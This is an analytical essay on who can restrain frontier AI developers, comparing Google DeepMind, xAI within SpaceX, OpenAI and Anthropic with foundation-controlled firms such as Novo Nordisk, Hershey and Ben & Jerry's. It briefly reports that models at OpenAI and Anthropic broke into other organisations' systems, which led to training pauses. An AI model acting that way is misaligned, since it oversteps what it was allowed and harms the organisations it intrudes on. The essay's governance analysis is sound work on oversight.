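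Finding suitable outsiders was also difficult, because people who know enough about AI to oversee a developer are often those who might found or finance a rival. *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quotes a passage on a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX that Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then helped to start OpenAI, which angered Hassabis.

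### The talks that ended in 2021

DeepMind's founders kept asking Google for more independence. They proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over. Google said independence made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

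DeepMind's accounts support Google's financial argument. In 2017 DeepMind charged other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. In 2019 it lost £477 million, or about $660 million, which was more than Google had paid for the company. Alphabet's directors would have found it hard to justify to shareholders giving control of such an investment to a body that had no obligations to them. OpenAI's early investors accepted a nonprofit's control, but they knew the terms before they invested.

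Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Journal's reporter identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. Her report did not mention what had happened to the Ethics Board of 2014. DeepMind said in a statement that it still had "operational autonomy", which normally means freedom in daily work, but the founders had asked for a structure in which Google would not make the final decisions.

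### Why DeepMind had so little leverage after the sale

Before January 2014 the founders could refuse to sell. Afterwards Google was the only shareholder, which let it appoint and replace DeepMind's directors. If Google had broken the Review Agreement, DeepMind would have been the obvious party to bring a lawsuit, but directors whom Google could replace would have had to approve it. A contract can avoid this problem by letting an outsider enforce it, as OpenAI's memorandum does with California's attorney general. Hodson mentions no outsider who could enforce the Review Agreement.

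DeepMind also needed its owner's money every year. It earned £54 million in 2017, which covered little more than a quarter of its staff costs and came from other Alphabet companies. An ethics board could not have made Google keep funding DeepMind's research, even if it had been able to forbid Google from using a technology.

The founders still had the loyalty of their researchers, whom Google did not want to lose to Facebook or Apple, and good publicity from successes such as AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go. Such loyalty is most useful when people are ready to leave together, as OpenAI's staff were in 2023 because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them. DeepMind's researchers have left a few at a time, which hurts Google but doesn't change who makes the decisions. In a single week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper,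 who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026).

DeepMind's health division was an early sign of how little protection the founders had. Suleyman set it up in 2016 to build Streams, an app to warn doctors when patients were getting worse. Because Streams needed hospital records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of outsiders and promised that Google would never link patient data to its own accounts or services. One panel member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was window-dressing. People familiar with the dispute told Hodson that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, though a DeepMind spokesperson had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that its members' freedom to speak out,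 without a duty of confidentiality, was better than those powers.

In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. It said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that the change did not entitle Google to use the data in other products, so Suleyman may have kept his promise in a narrow sense. The panel's members had no vote on the takeover, though they could criticise it in public.

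### Who can stop a Google model

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to "accelerate our progress in AI", according to Google DeepMind's announcement. Hassabis led the combined unit until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice-president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu does not have the title of chief executive and that employees saw this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputes that and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

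No one outside Google is publicly known to have the power to block a Gemini release. The managers responsible for releases report to Pichai, who reports to Alphabet's board. Shareholders elect that board, and Google gave its founders shares with extra votes before it went public. A regulator or a court might intervene under general law, but nobody with a duty to the public has a role in the company's own release process.

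The closest thing to a public test was a Pentagon contract. It was one of the defence contracts that led to what Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) calls a very public fight between Google and its own staff. A researcher who resigned over the contract wrote in Transformer that Google had signed away its ability to restrict how the military uses its AI, and had made no concessions to staff who objected. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a personal account by turntrout, describes months of lobbying, partly out of fear that Google would give in to the kind of threats the Pentagon had made when it told Anthropic to hand over its AI without restrictions.

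This account gives only the view of someone who thought the contract wrong in principle. An independent board might also have approved it, because working for an elected government's armed forces is not obviously contrary to the public good. But the board would have had to consider the objections and take responsibility for its decision, whereas Google's employees could only try to persuade their managers.

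### xAI's year as a public benefit corporation

Musk started xAI in 2023 and incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. Its purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The phrase mentions neither AI nor safety, so almost any lawful business could claim to meet it.

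Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its performance every year and publish a report on its public impact. A Delaware PBC can assess itself every two years and has to report only to its shareholders. But xAI never published the impact reports that experts expected, according to Dailymotion's summary of CNBC's reporting.

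In May 2024 xAI gave up its public benefit status, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites filings with Nevada's secretary of state. To do this, a company amends its articles of incorporation with its shareholders' approval and files the change with that office, which records it without judging its merits. Only shareholders therefore had a formal chance to object, and because xAI was private, these were Musk and investors who had chosen to back him. Even a strict voting threshold would have protected the status only if someone willing to oppose Musk held enough shares.

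xAI did not have to tell anyone else that it had dropped its public benefit status. OpenAI had to negotiate with two attorneys general because it had begun as a charity, and a listed company would have had to inform the stock market, but xAI was neither a former charity nor listed. Its filing was a public record that people had to look up, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, eventually did so. CNBC reported the change in 2025.

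Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the public benefit corporations on 5 May 2025, a year after it dropped that status. That month Musk's own lawyer also described it as one in a court filing in the lawsuit against OpenAI. The campaign group accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then dropping it. Whatever Musk intended, the status evidently made so little difference to the company's daily work that even his lawyer did not notice its loss.

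Dropping public benefit status probably had little direct effect on xAI's decisions, because a benefit corporation's directors have wide discretion and the public cannot sue them. The larger loss was the annual report, which would have given outsiders a regular statement to check against xAI's conduct if the company had published it.

### SpaceX and Musk's votes

xAI merged with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as transactions between "entities under common control", an accounting term that here means Musk controlled both sides. xAI thus became, like DeepMind, a loss-making laboratory inside a richer parent. SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while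 its satellite internet service, Starlink, brought in nearly 70% of the company's 2025 revenue, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The difference is that the laboratory's founder also controls the parent.

In May 2026, SpaceX published its plan to list on the Nasdaq. The public could buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Before the offering, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, giving him 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). These figures imply that Class B accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the votes, so selling more Class A shares to the public barely reduces his control. Fortune (2026) reports that overseers of pension funds objected in a letter that other shareholders would carry most of the economic risk without a real say in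 decisions. The letter gave a lower figure for his control, 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity.

Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, according to a passage of the filing quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026). He also elects most of the board while he holds a majority of Class B, and the rest while he holds a majority of all the votes. To lose the Class B majority, he would have to part with about 47% of his Class B shares, or about 93% if the shares he sold turned into Class A, as they do at many companies.

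Shareholders will also struggle to sue Musk. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law allows it to bar lawsuits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of its stock. Another rule requires arbitration and prevents class actions, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in the article, 3% would be worth $45 billion. A shareholder needs about $2 million of stock to sue Anthropic over its public benefit duty. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, said SpaceX was "closing off every possible avenue for shareholders to have any influence at all".

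SpaceX argues in its prospectus that Musk has been a driving force behind its growth and innovation. This is hard to dispute, and investors knew the terms when they bought shares. But in July 2025, when Musk wanted more votes at Tesla before building up its AI work, he said he should have "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". Nobody else can remove him from SpaceX, which now owns his main AI company.

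The remaining limits on Musk are informal. In April 2026 Wang, a Reuters reporter, described a board of nine with Musk as chairman. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists the other members as the finance chief, several investors and a Google executive, Donald Harrison. They can advise Musk and owe the company legal duties, but he can replace them. Anthropic may have more influence than any of these directors, because it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, and SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion. But Anthropic needs the computing, and there is no sign that it has used its position to press xAI on safety.

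### Structure and conduct

| | Google DeepMind | xAI, within SpaceX | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors above it | Alphabet's shareholders; founders have extra votes | Musk | The Foundation | The Trust four, the founders' votes three |
| Who can dismiss its top executive | Google's management | Only Musk | Two-thirds of the non-employee directors | A majority of the board |
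| Body outside management that can stop a release | None known | None known | The Safety and Security Committee | The board, through the Trust's directors |

The effect of structure shows most clearly in how much freedom executives have. Hassabis founded his laboratory and won a Nobel prize for work done there, but he could not obtain the legal form he wanted. He described his departure as chief executive as his own decision, and it may have been, but nothing in Google's structure would have protected him if Pichai had wanted him to go. Google can easily restrain the head of its AI laboratory, but it does so on behalf of its owner, which does nothing to reduce commercial pressure. At SpaceX, by contrast, neither investors nor anyone else has more than minimal power over Musk. Anthropic's shares also concentrate votes, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows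 ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sees Musk's influence in the design. However, seven founders share those votes and cannot use them to fill the Trust's four seats.

The companies' conduct on safety is harder to compare. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and published accounts of serious incidents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late then, but sources inside the company blamed low morale, among other things, and none mentioned caution. When Hassabis stepped aside, Pichai told staff they had to "accelerate all this work". xAI did not publish even the impact reports that its first legal form required. On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with independent bodies, look more careful.

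There are good reasons not to credit OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's Trust with the difference. Both companies paused after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the public record does not show that either body ordered a pause. The Trust was also in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic are no clearer as evidence, since the trustees cannot accept or refuse contracts.

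The companies' commercial positions differed too. Axios described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that is behind has more reason to hurry. OpenAI was also answering to two attorneys general. Differences in disclosure make the comparison even less reliable, because a company that reports its failures can look worse than one that does not report the same failures.

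Founders who worry about AI are more likely to set up an independent body and also more likely to delay a model, so the two could go together even if the body had no effect. DeepMind's founders wanted outside control and did not get it. If their beliefs had been enough, DeepMind should have kept much of its independence anyway, but it did not. Musk warned about AI for years and set up xAI as a benefit corporation, then dropped that status when nobody could stop him. Neither case proves that a trust or foundation would have changed a particular safety decision, but in both, the founders' early intentions gave no lasting protection without someone able to enforce them.

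Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation. Dean told the New York Times that the company might make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. Google will be an investor and the company's cloud provider, so Discovery Loop will depend on Google for some of its money and computing, as DeepMind did, but Google will not own all of its shares, as it did with DeepMind.

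## Older precedents: Novo Nordisk, Hershey, and Ben and Jerry's

OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are too young to have much of a record, but three companies outside AI have had similar arrangements for longer. A foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and a charitable trust controls the American chocolate company Hershey. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's belongs to a larger company but has a board that looks after its social mission. Each arrangement has gone through a serious dispute.

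### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company, Novo Holdings. The foundation reports that Novo Holdings had about 28.1% of the share capital and 77.1% of the votes at the end of 2024. Novo Holdings has since put its share of the votes at 77.3%. Its share of the votes is larger than its share of the capital because it owns all the A shares, which each carry ten times as many votes as a listed B share. By these figures, the A shares make up roughly a quarter of the capital, so the foundation could sell every B share it owns and still cast about three-quarters of the votes.

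The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*. The foundation has two aims: to provide a stable basis for the business and research of the companies it controls, and to support scientific and humanitarian causes. Its directors choose new board members themselves. An older version of its *Articles of Association* requires a two-thirds vote for each new member and reserves at least two seats for people with a medical or scientific background.

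In 2025 Novo Nordisk was trying to revive Wegovy's sales and had just replaced its chief executive. Its board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors*. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, announced that the two sides could not agree and that he and six independent directors would leave. Only the head of Novo Holdings and four members elected by employees would remain on the twelve-person board (Novo Nordisk, 2025). On 14 November shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. He was a former chief executive of the company and already headed its biggest shareholder (Fortune, 2025).

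The foundation needed only 24 days from the announcement to the vote. Lund and his colleagues had no realistic way to resist an owner with 77% of the votes, and they stepped down without making shareholders vote them out. The speed left the board incomplete, because one of the foundation's candidates dropped out before the meeting and the foundation left the new board to look for two more directors by March 2026. Still, a holder that has made up its mind can evidently use the power to elect directors quickly. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, left one of their four board seats empty from May 2026 until at least October.

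The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power over directors for commercial reasons. Deccan Herald describes the dispute as a disagreement over strategy, and the foundation wanted the company to change faster. This was within its purpose, since a drug company can't provide stability if it loses its market. So an owner with no private shareholders can still add to commercial pressure. The OpenAI Foundation, which also gains from a higher share price, could use its power over directors in the same way.

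### What the research on foundation ownership can show

Many other Danish companies are owned by enterprise foundations. *Enterprise Foundations* (Thomsen and Kavadis, 2022) defines these as independent, self-governing entities that own companies but have no owners themselves. Standard economic theory predicts that they will do badly, because nobody can discipline their directors and many keep most of their wealth in one business. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has been testing that prediction since the 1990s.

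Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, used accounting data on the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. To his surprise, the foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those with personal owners or dispersed shareholders. *The Performance of Danish Foundation Owned Companies* (2023) covers nearly all foundation-owned companies in the country, with data from 2000 to 2012. It estimates that they account for 5% to 10% of Danish economic activity, and for most of the country's stock market value and research spending.

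The results on stability are more striking than those on profit. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that foundations are much more stable owners than other kinds of owner. Related Danish work found that foundation-owned companies borrow less and are more likely to survive. Thomsen reports in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies, and attributes this to owners who care more about the company thriving than about short-term profit.

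It is hard to tell how much of this the foundations cause. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the sample probably starts with better companies. A foundation-owned company can also last longer without being better run, because an ordinary company often disappears when a rival buys it at a good price, while a foundation that must keep control, as Novo Nordisk's must, will refuse the offer. Because ownership is stable, researchers also have few chances to compare the same company before and after a change of owner. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer, is paying for a database that will match foundation-owned companies around the world with comparable ones, according to its *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. Matching will help with differences that researchers can measure, such as size and industry, but less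 with the character of the founders.

Foundations have also paid for much of this research. *Performance Drivers in Foundation-owned Firms* (Kuhn and Thomsen, 2018) lists grants from nine of them, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. The researchers say they worked without interference, and their results are modest enough to be believable. Thomsen doesn't claim that foundation ownership works by itself. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, finds the model financially sustainable but warns that it needs "a climate of good governance that cannot be taken for granted".

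The studies measure company outcomes, mostly profits and survival. An AI developer could do well on both and still release something dangerous. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's Trust makes it a foundation-owned company. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022) describes a study by Thomsen and David Schroeder that counts a company as foundation-owned if a foundation is its largest owner and has at least 10% of the votes. The Trust has no economic stake in Anthropic and votes on little except the choice of directors. The research is good evidence against the common objection that a company must decline if nobody with a financial interest controls it, but it is hardly evidence about safety.

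### Hershey's trustees try to sell

The Hershey trust had almost the same voting power as Novo Nordisk's foundation, with 77% of the votes and 31% of the common stock in 2002, according to the Southeast Missourian. But its trustees believed they were free to sell. According to Fortune (2016), a 1909 deed obliges the trust to support the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for children from low-income families, and the trust owes no such duty to the company's other shareholders. More than half of the trust's $5.4 billion endowment was in Hershey stock, and in July 2002 the trustees announced that they wanted to sell their controlling stake to spread the risk.

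This was an ordinary, prudent financial decision, since a bad decade for one chocolate company could have damaged the school. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for Hershey, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes made a lower joint bid. Former pupils, residents of the town of Hershey and Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, objected. Fisher went to the Dauphin County Orphans' Court, which supervises charitable trusts there, and argued that a sale would do "irreparable harm" to the town, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Injunction Contested*. The company employed about 6,200 people in the area.

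Judge Warren Morgan issued a temporary injunction in September. The trust appealed, and its lawyer argued that Fisher's intervention was unprecedented and exceeded his authority, Fox News reported. The trustees then turned down Wrigley's offer and called off the sale. They also promised Fisher not to sell control without advance notice and the Orphans' Court's approval, according to Just Food. In October, Morgan dismissed his injunction because there was no longer a sale to stop. But he ordered the trust to notify the attorney general promptly if it ever intended to sell again, and wrote that its members had lost interest in the trust's charitable purpose, PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Slams Hershey Trust* reported.

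An outside official therefore took less than two months to stop trustees whom nobody else could have stopped. It is less clear whether he acted for the right people. The trust exists for poor children, but Fisher's main argument concerned jobs and tax revenue. Pennsylvanians elect their attorney general, and the school's pupils, unlike the workers and residents, could not vote. Fisher's office also disputed that the trust needed to sell, and a charity's supervisor may reasonably ask whether a drastic step is necessary. But the trustees had a plausible case that selling would serve the school.

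Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, measured how Hershey's market value changed when the trust put the company up for sale. They calculate that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth and kept the company under a worse form of ownership. Their estimate is strong evidence of investors' losses but weaker evidence of society's, because buyers sometimes pay more when they expect to close plants or cut wages, and the people affected bear those losses.

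The trust's holdings did not become safer. By 2016 Hershey made up more than two-thirds of its investments, and Fortune (2016) quoted Robert Sitkoff, a Harvard law professor, as saying that the trust was exposing money meant "to rescue needy children" to a needless risk. The trust had by then stopped other deals, including talks about a tie-up with Cadbury in 2007. In effect, the 2002 intervention pushed it towards keeping control regardless of price.

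Routine supervision has been less impressive, and an attorney general who can stop a sale within weeks may still miss years of poor management. In February 2011 Robert Reese, a former trustee, asked the Orphans' Court to look into claims that the charity had misused millions of dollars. He withdrew two months later because his eyesight was failing, and said he believed the attorney general's office would investigate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Court action against Hershey is pulled* (2011). The charity called his case unnecessary. When another bidder appeared in 2016, the trust was under investigation and a scandal had thrown the attorney general's office into chaos.

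### Ben & Jerry's and a board that depends on a contract

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement gave the company its own board, with a majority of independent directors and primary responsibility for the social mission. The board could prevent the chief executive from introducing a product, changing its standards, approving marketing or licensing the brand. Unilever could remove independent directors only if a majority of them requested it in writing. These terms appear in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing that presents one side's case but quotes the contract. It also quotes Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief lawyer, explaining that the board would last because Unilever could not "run out the clock."

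Ben and Jerry's independent directors had strong formal rights but owned no shares. Unilever owned the company, employed its managers and funded its charitable foundation, which received more than $68 million over 24 years. By the directors' own account, the arrangement worked for two decades, during which they kept a Vermont factory open and resisted cheaper ingredients.

The serious conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the rights to the brand there to an Israeli businessman, and the directors sued in July 2022 to block the deal, as Fortune (2022) reported. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's responsibility for the mission and to pay charities and Palestinian farmers. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for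 a ceasefire in Gaza. They later alleged that it had also blocked a post critical of Donald Trump and forced out a chief executive who cooperated with them. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum in December 2025. Within days, Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years in office, including years already served, and told them to reaffirm a code of conduct. The limit made three directors ineligible, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January, six of the board's eight members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

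Magnum says the directors had become "ineligible", according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). The directors reply that disqualifying them has the same effect as removing them, and that the contract allows removal only at their request. Nine years is a common limit for independent directors, and the company presented the change as better governance, The Shelby Report (2025) noted. But the parent company adopted the limit during a lawsuit and applied it to years served before the limit existed, which makes the change look much less routine.

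On 21 August 2026 federal judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He acknowledged a tension between the board's authority over the mission and the limits on its power to sue, but held that the agreement lists the board's powers exhaustively and that they "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", as DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes him. The owner could bring such a case but would be suing itself. The judge's reasoning concerns who may sue, so it leaves open whether Unilever wrongly silenced the company. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue some missed payments on their own behalf.

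Five days later the company announced three new independent directors, whom it had found through a search firm. They are a civil rights lawyer and two experienced leaders of social and environmental organisations, and they hold three of the five seats. A spokesperson told VTDigger, a Vermont news site, that the appointments followed the merger agreement. Cohen called the appointments improper (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). Under the original agreement, the independent directors would have chosen their own successors. What happened to their predecessors gives the new directors a reason to be careful, though they may still be willing to criticise Magnum.

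Funding has been as much of a weakness as voting power. The charitable foundation asked to join the lawsuit in December 2025, after its approved funding had stopped (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). The company now plans to replace that foundation. In October 2026 Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a deal to move the brand into employee ownership. The deal would need Magnum's approval, and Magnum says the brand is not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*).

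In September 2026 Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive behaviour, of appointing friends to the board and of directing about $350,000 from the charitable foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Her lawyers call this character assassination, and the directors' filing states that an audit of the foundation found no wrongdoing. No court has ruled on the accusations. If Magnum proves them, they would support Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians who choose each other and answer to nobody, but they would not explain why Magnum needed rules that led to the departure of all the independent directors.

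### What carries over to AI developers

The clearest lesson is that a body with enough votes to replace directors is in a stronger position than one that relies on a contract. Novo Nordisk's foundation had the votes to change the board without asking a judge. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had a contract with their owner, and when the owner read it differently, they had to go to court. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are more like Novo Nordisk's foundation, because their main power is to elect directors through their own shares. The approval right of OpenAI's safety committee is closer to the Ben & Jerry's arrangement, since it relies partly on an unpublished contract with the company. The committee has better support than the Ben & Jerry's directors had, because the Foundation can replace the company's directors and California can sue over promises made to the state. Even so, the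 contract should state plainly who may enforce it.

Smaller rules, such as term limits, can weaken a board. At Ben & Jerry's, Magnum left the directors' formal powers in the contract but used term limits to change who was eligible to use them. The same method could work on OpenAI's safety committee, whose members' seats are mostly unprotected.

The Hershey case is relevant to OpenAI's dependence on attorneys general. California insisted that OpenAI give notice before moving its headquarters out of the state, which suggests that local jobs and taxes matter to its attorney general. An attorney general could stop a plan that harmed the public, as Fisher believed he was doing, but might also hesitate to press for a long pause at a large local employer. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may live in other states or countries and have no vote in California or Delaware.

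Novo Nordisk's foundation can keep its A shares indefinitely because the company sells profitable medicines and doesn't need to keep raising vast sums from new shareholders. AI developers do need such sums, and special voting shares don't end their dependence on lenders and cloud providers. The OpenAI Foundation at least has its own wealth, so it could pay for independent safety staff even if the company became uncooperative. But Anthropic's trustees rely on the company for resources, as the directors of Ben & Jerry's did.

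The older companies' timescales don't carry over to frontier AI developers either. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might be at the Critical level. Novo Nordisk's foundation took almost as long just to replace a board, even though it had overwhelming voting power and candidates ready. The Hershey injunction came about six weeks after the sale was announced. The second Ben & Jerry's lawsuit took 21 months to reach a ruling on which claims could proceed, long enough for a developer to release several generations of models. For release decisions, a body therefore needs either a power it can use at once or directors already in office who will use theirs.

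The harm at stake in the older disputes was also mostly repairable. If the former directors of Ben & Jerry's win, a judge can order Magnum to reinstate them and pay what it owes. If Hershey's trustees were wrong to keep the company, they can still sell it. No court could reverse a cyberattack that an AI model had carried out, or take back instructions for a biological weapon after a model had given them to someone.

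## Whether one body can restrain both an executive and commercial pressure

The bodies that oversee frontier AI developers differ most in what they can stop and in who can undo their decisions. Google DeepMind and xAI have no independent body, so their columns below describe their parent companies' boards.

| | OpenAI's board, 2023 | OpenAI Foundation and its SSC, since 2025 | Anthropic's Trust, since the listing | Alphabet's board (Google DeepMind) | SpaceX's board (xAI) |
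|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Its own members | The Foundation's directors choose each other and the committee | Serving trustees, after consulting the company | Shareholders; Google's founders have extra votes | Musk |
| Who can remove it? | Its own majority | A majority of the Foundation's directors | Fellow trustees, when one-year terms end | The same shareholders | Musk |
| What can it stop? | Anything; it could also dismiss the chief executive | The committee can halt a release; the Foundation can replace the company's directors | Nothing itself; it elects four of seven directors | Anything at Google | Most things, but it can't dismiss Musk |
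| What is it told? | What executives reported | What the company's board hears, and what it reasonably requests | Notice of certain actions, and what it reasonably requests | What managers report | What Musk and his managers report |
| Who can override it? | In practice, staff and Microsoft | The full Foundation board, by changing the committee's members | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading | Shareholders, by electing other directors | Musk |
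| What do its members stand to gain? | Nothing for the three independent directors; the other three worked for the company | Several directors run firms that do business with OpenAI | No shares, but one trustee left for a job at the company | Pay and seats that depend on shareholders | Several are investors |

Managers supply most of what each body knows, although OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees can at least ask for more. The companies differ much more in who can override a decision. In 2023, pressure from staff and Microsoft reversed the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman. Today, the other directors could overrule the committee at OpenAI, and the founders and employees could undo a decision at Anthropic. At SpaceX, that power belongs to Elon Musk, the person a board would most need to restrain.

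Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a body that can quickly stop a release and whose members are also protected from removal. OpenAI's committee can halt a release at once, but six Foundation directors could replace its members. Anthropic's managers can't remove a trustee on their own, but the trustees act only through the directors they elect, who may never review a release. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to leave such decisions to the board.

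### The case for a single safeguard

Two weeks after Altman's return in 2023, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). One body could do both if it had the power to stop the company, a truthful account of what the company was doing, and nothing to gain from letting it continue.

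A single body also has some advantages over two. A chief executive can't play one overseer off against another, and evidence about one danger is often evidence about the other. Directors who discover that someone misreported a safety check learn about both the model and the person. The 2023 complaints against Altman were partly of this kind. But what each condition requires depends on which danger the body faces.

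A veto over releases is well suited to restraining commercial pressure, which is usually strongest when a product is ready to sell. It might not stop a leader who wanted to escape control, because he could use unreleased systems inside the company. The useful powers against him would be to dismiss him and cut off his access. OpenAI's committee has the veto, while the power to dismiss lies with the company's directors, whom the Foundation can replace. Dismissal is also much harder to carry out than a veto. A company can delay a model and continue its other work, but a board that dismisses a chief executive needs a successor whom the staff will accept and a computing supplier that will keep serving the company.

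How a body can get accurate information also depends on whether it is restraining an executive or commercial pressure. Under commercial pressure, information tends to go missing without anyone lying. The staff on call at OpenAI in June 2026 let a test continue after an alert, and nothing public suggests that they were hiding it from the committee. A rule that certain alerts must go to the committee within a day would deal with most such failures, but it would do little about a chief executive who decides what the reports contain. To restrain such an executive, the body needs a source he doesn't control. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had essentially one, Mira Murati, who was soon campaigning for Sam Altman's return.

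Having no financial stake protects members better against investors than against a persuasive executive. A trustee without shares loses no money when the share price falls, but still sits in meetings with the chief executive, relies on him for explanations, and may like him. Approving the executive's proposals carries no risk for the trustee, whereas refusing could lose him friendships and perhaps his seat. Removing the trustee's financial stake doesn't give him an incentive to refuse, and Fried and Reiter add that a company can't write an incentive for pursuing a goal as open-ended as the benefit of society.

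The argument for a single body holds only if its designers deliberately give it powers to restrain both the executive and commercial pressure. A body that can only stop releases guards against commercial pressure but does very little to restrain an executive.

### Who can help against a founder

Shielding a company from investors usually means giving their votes to somebody else, most obviously the founders. Anthropic's founders received 50.1% of the general vote in the same listing that exposed the company to the stock market. Musk's votes protect SpaceX from impatient shareholders just as well, but they also keep anyone else from restraining him.

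Investors, staff and large partners are the groups best placed to check a chief executive, because investors can withhold money, staff can leave, and a partner can refuse computing power. All of them also have reasons to want the company to grow. An independent body that wants to confront a chief executive will look to these groups for help, and whether they give it depends on how the chief executive's conduct affects their financial interests.

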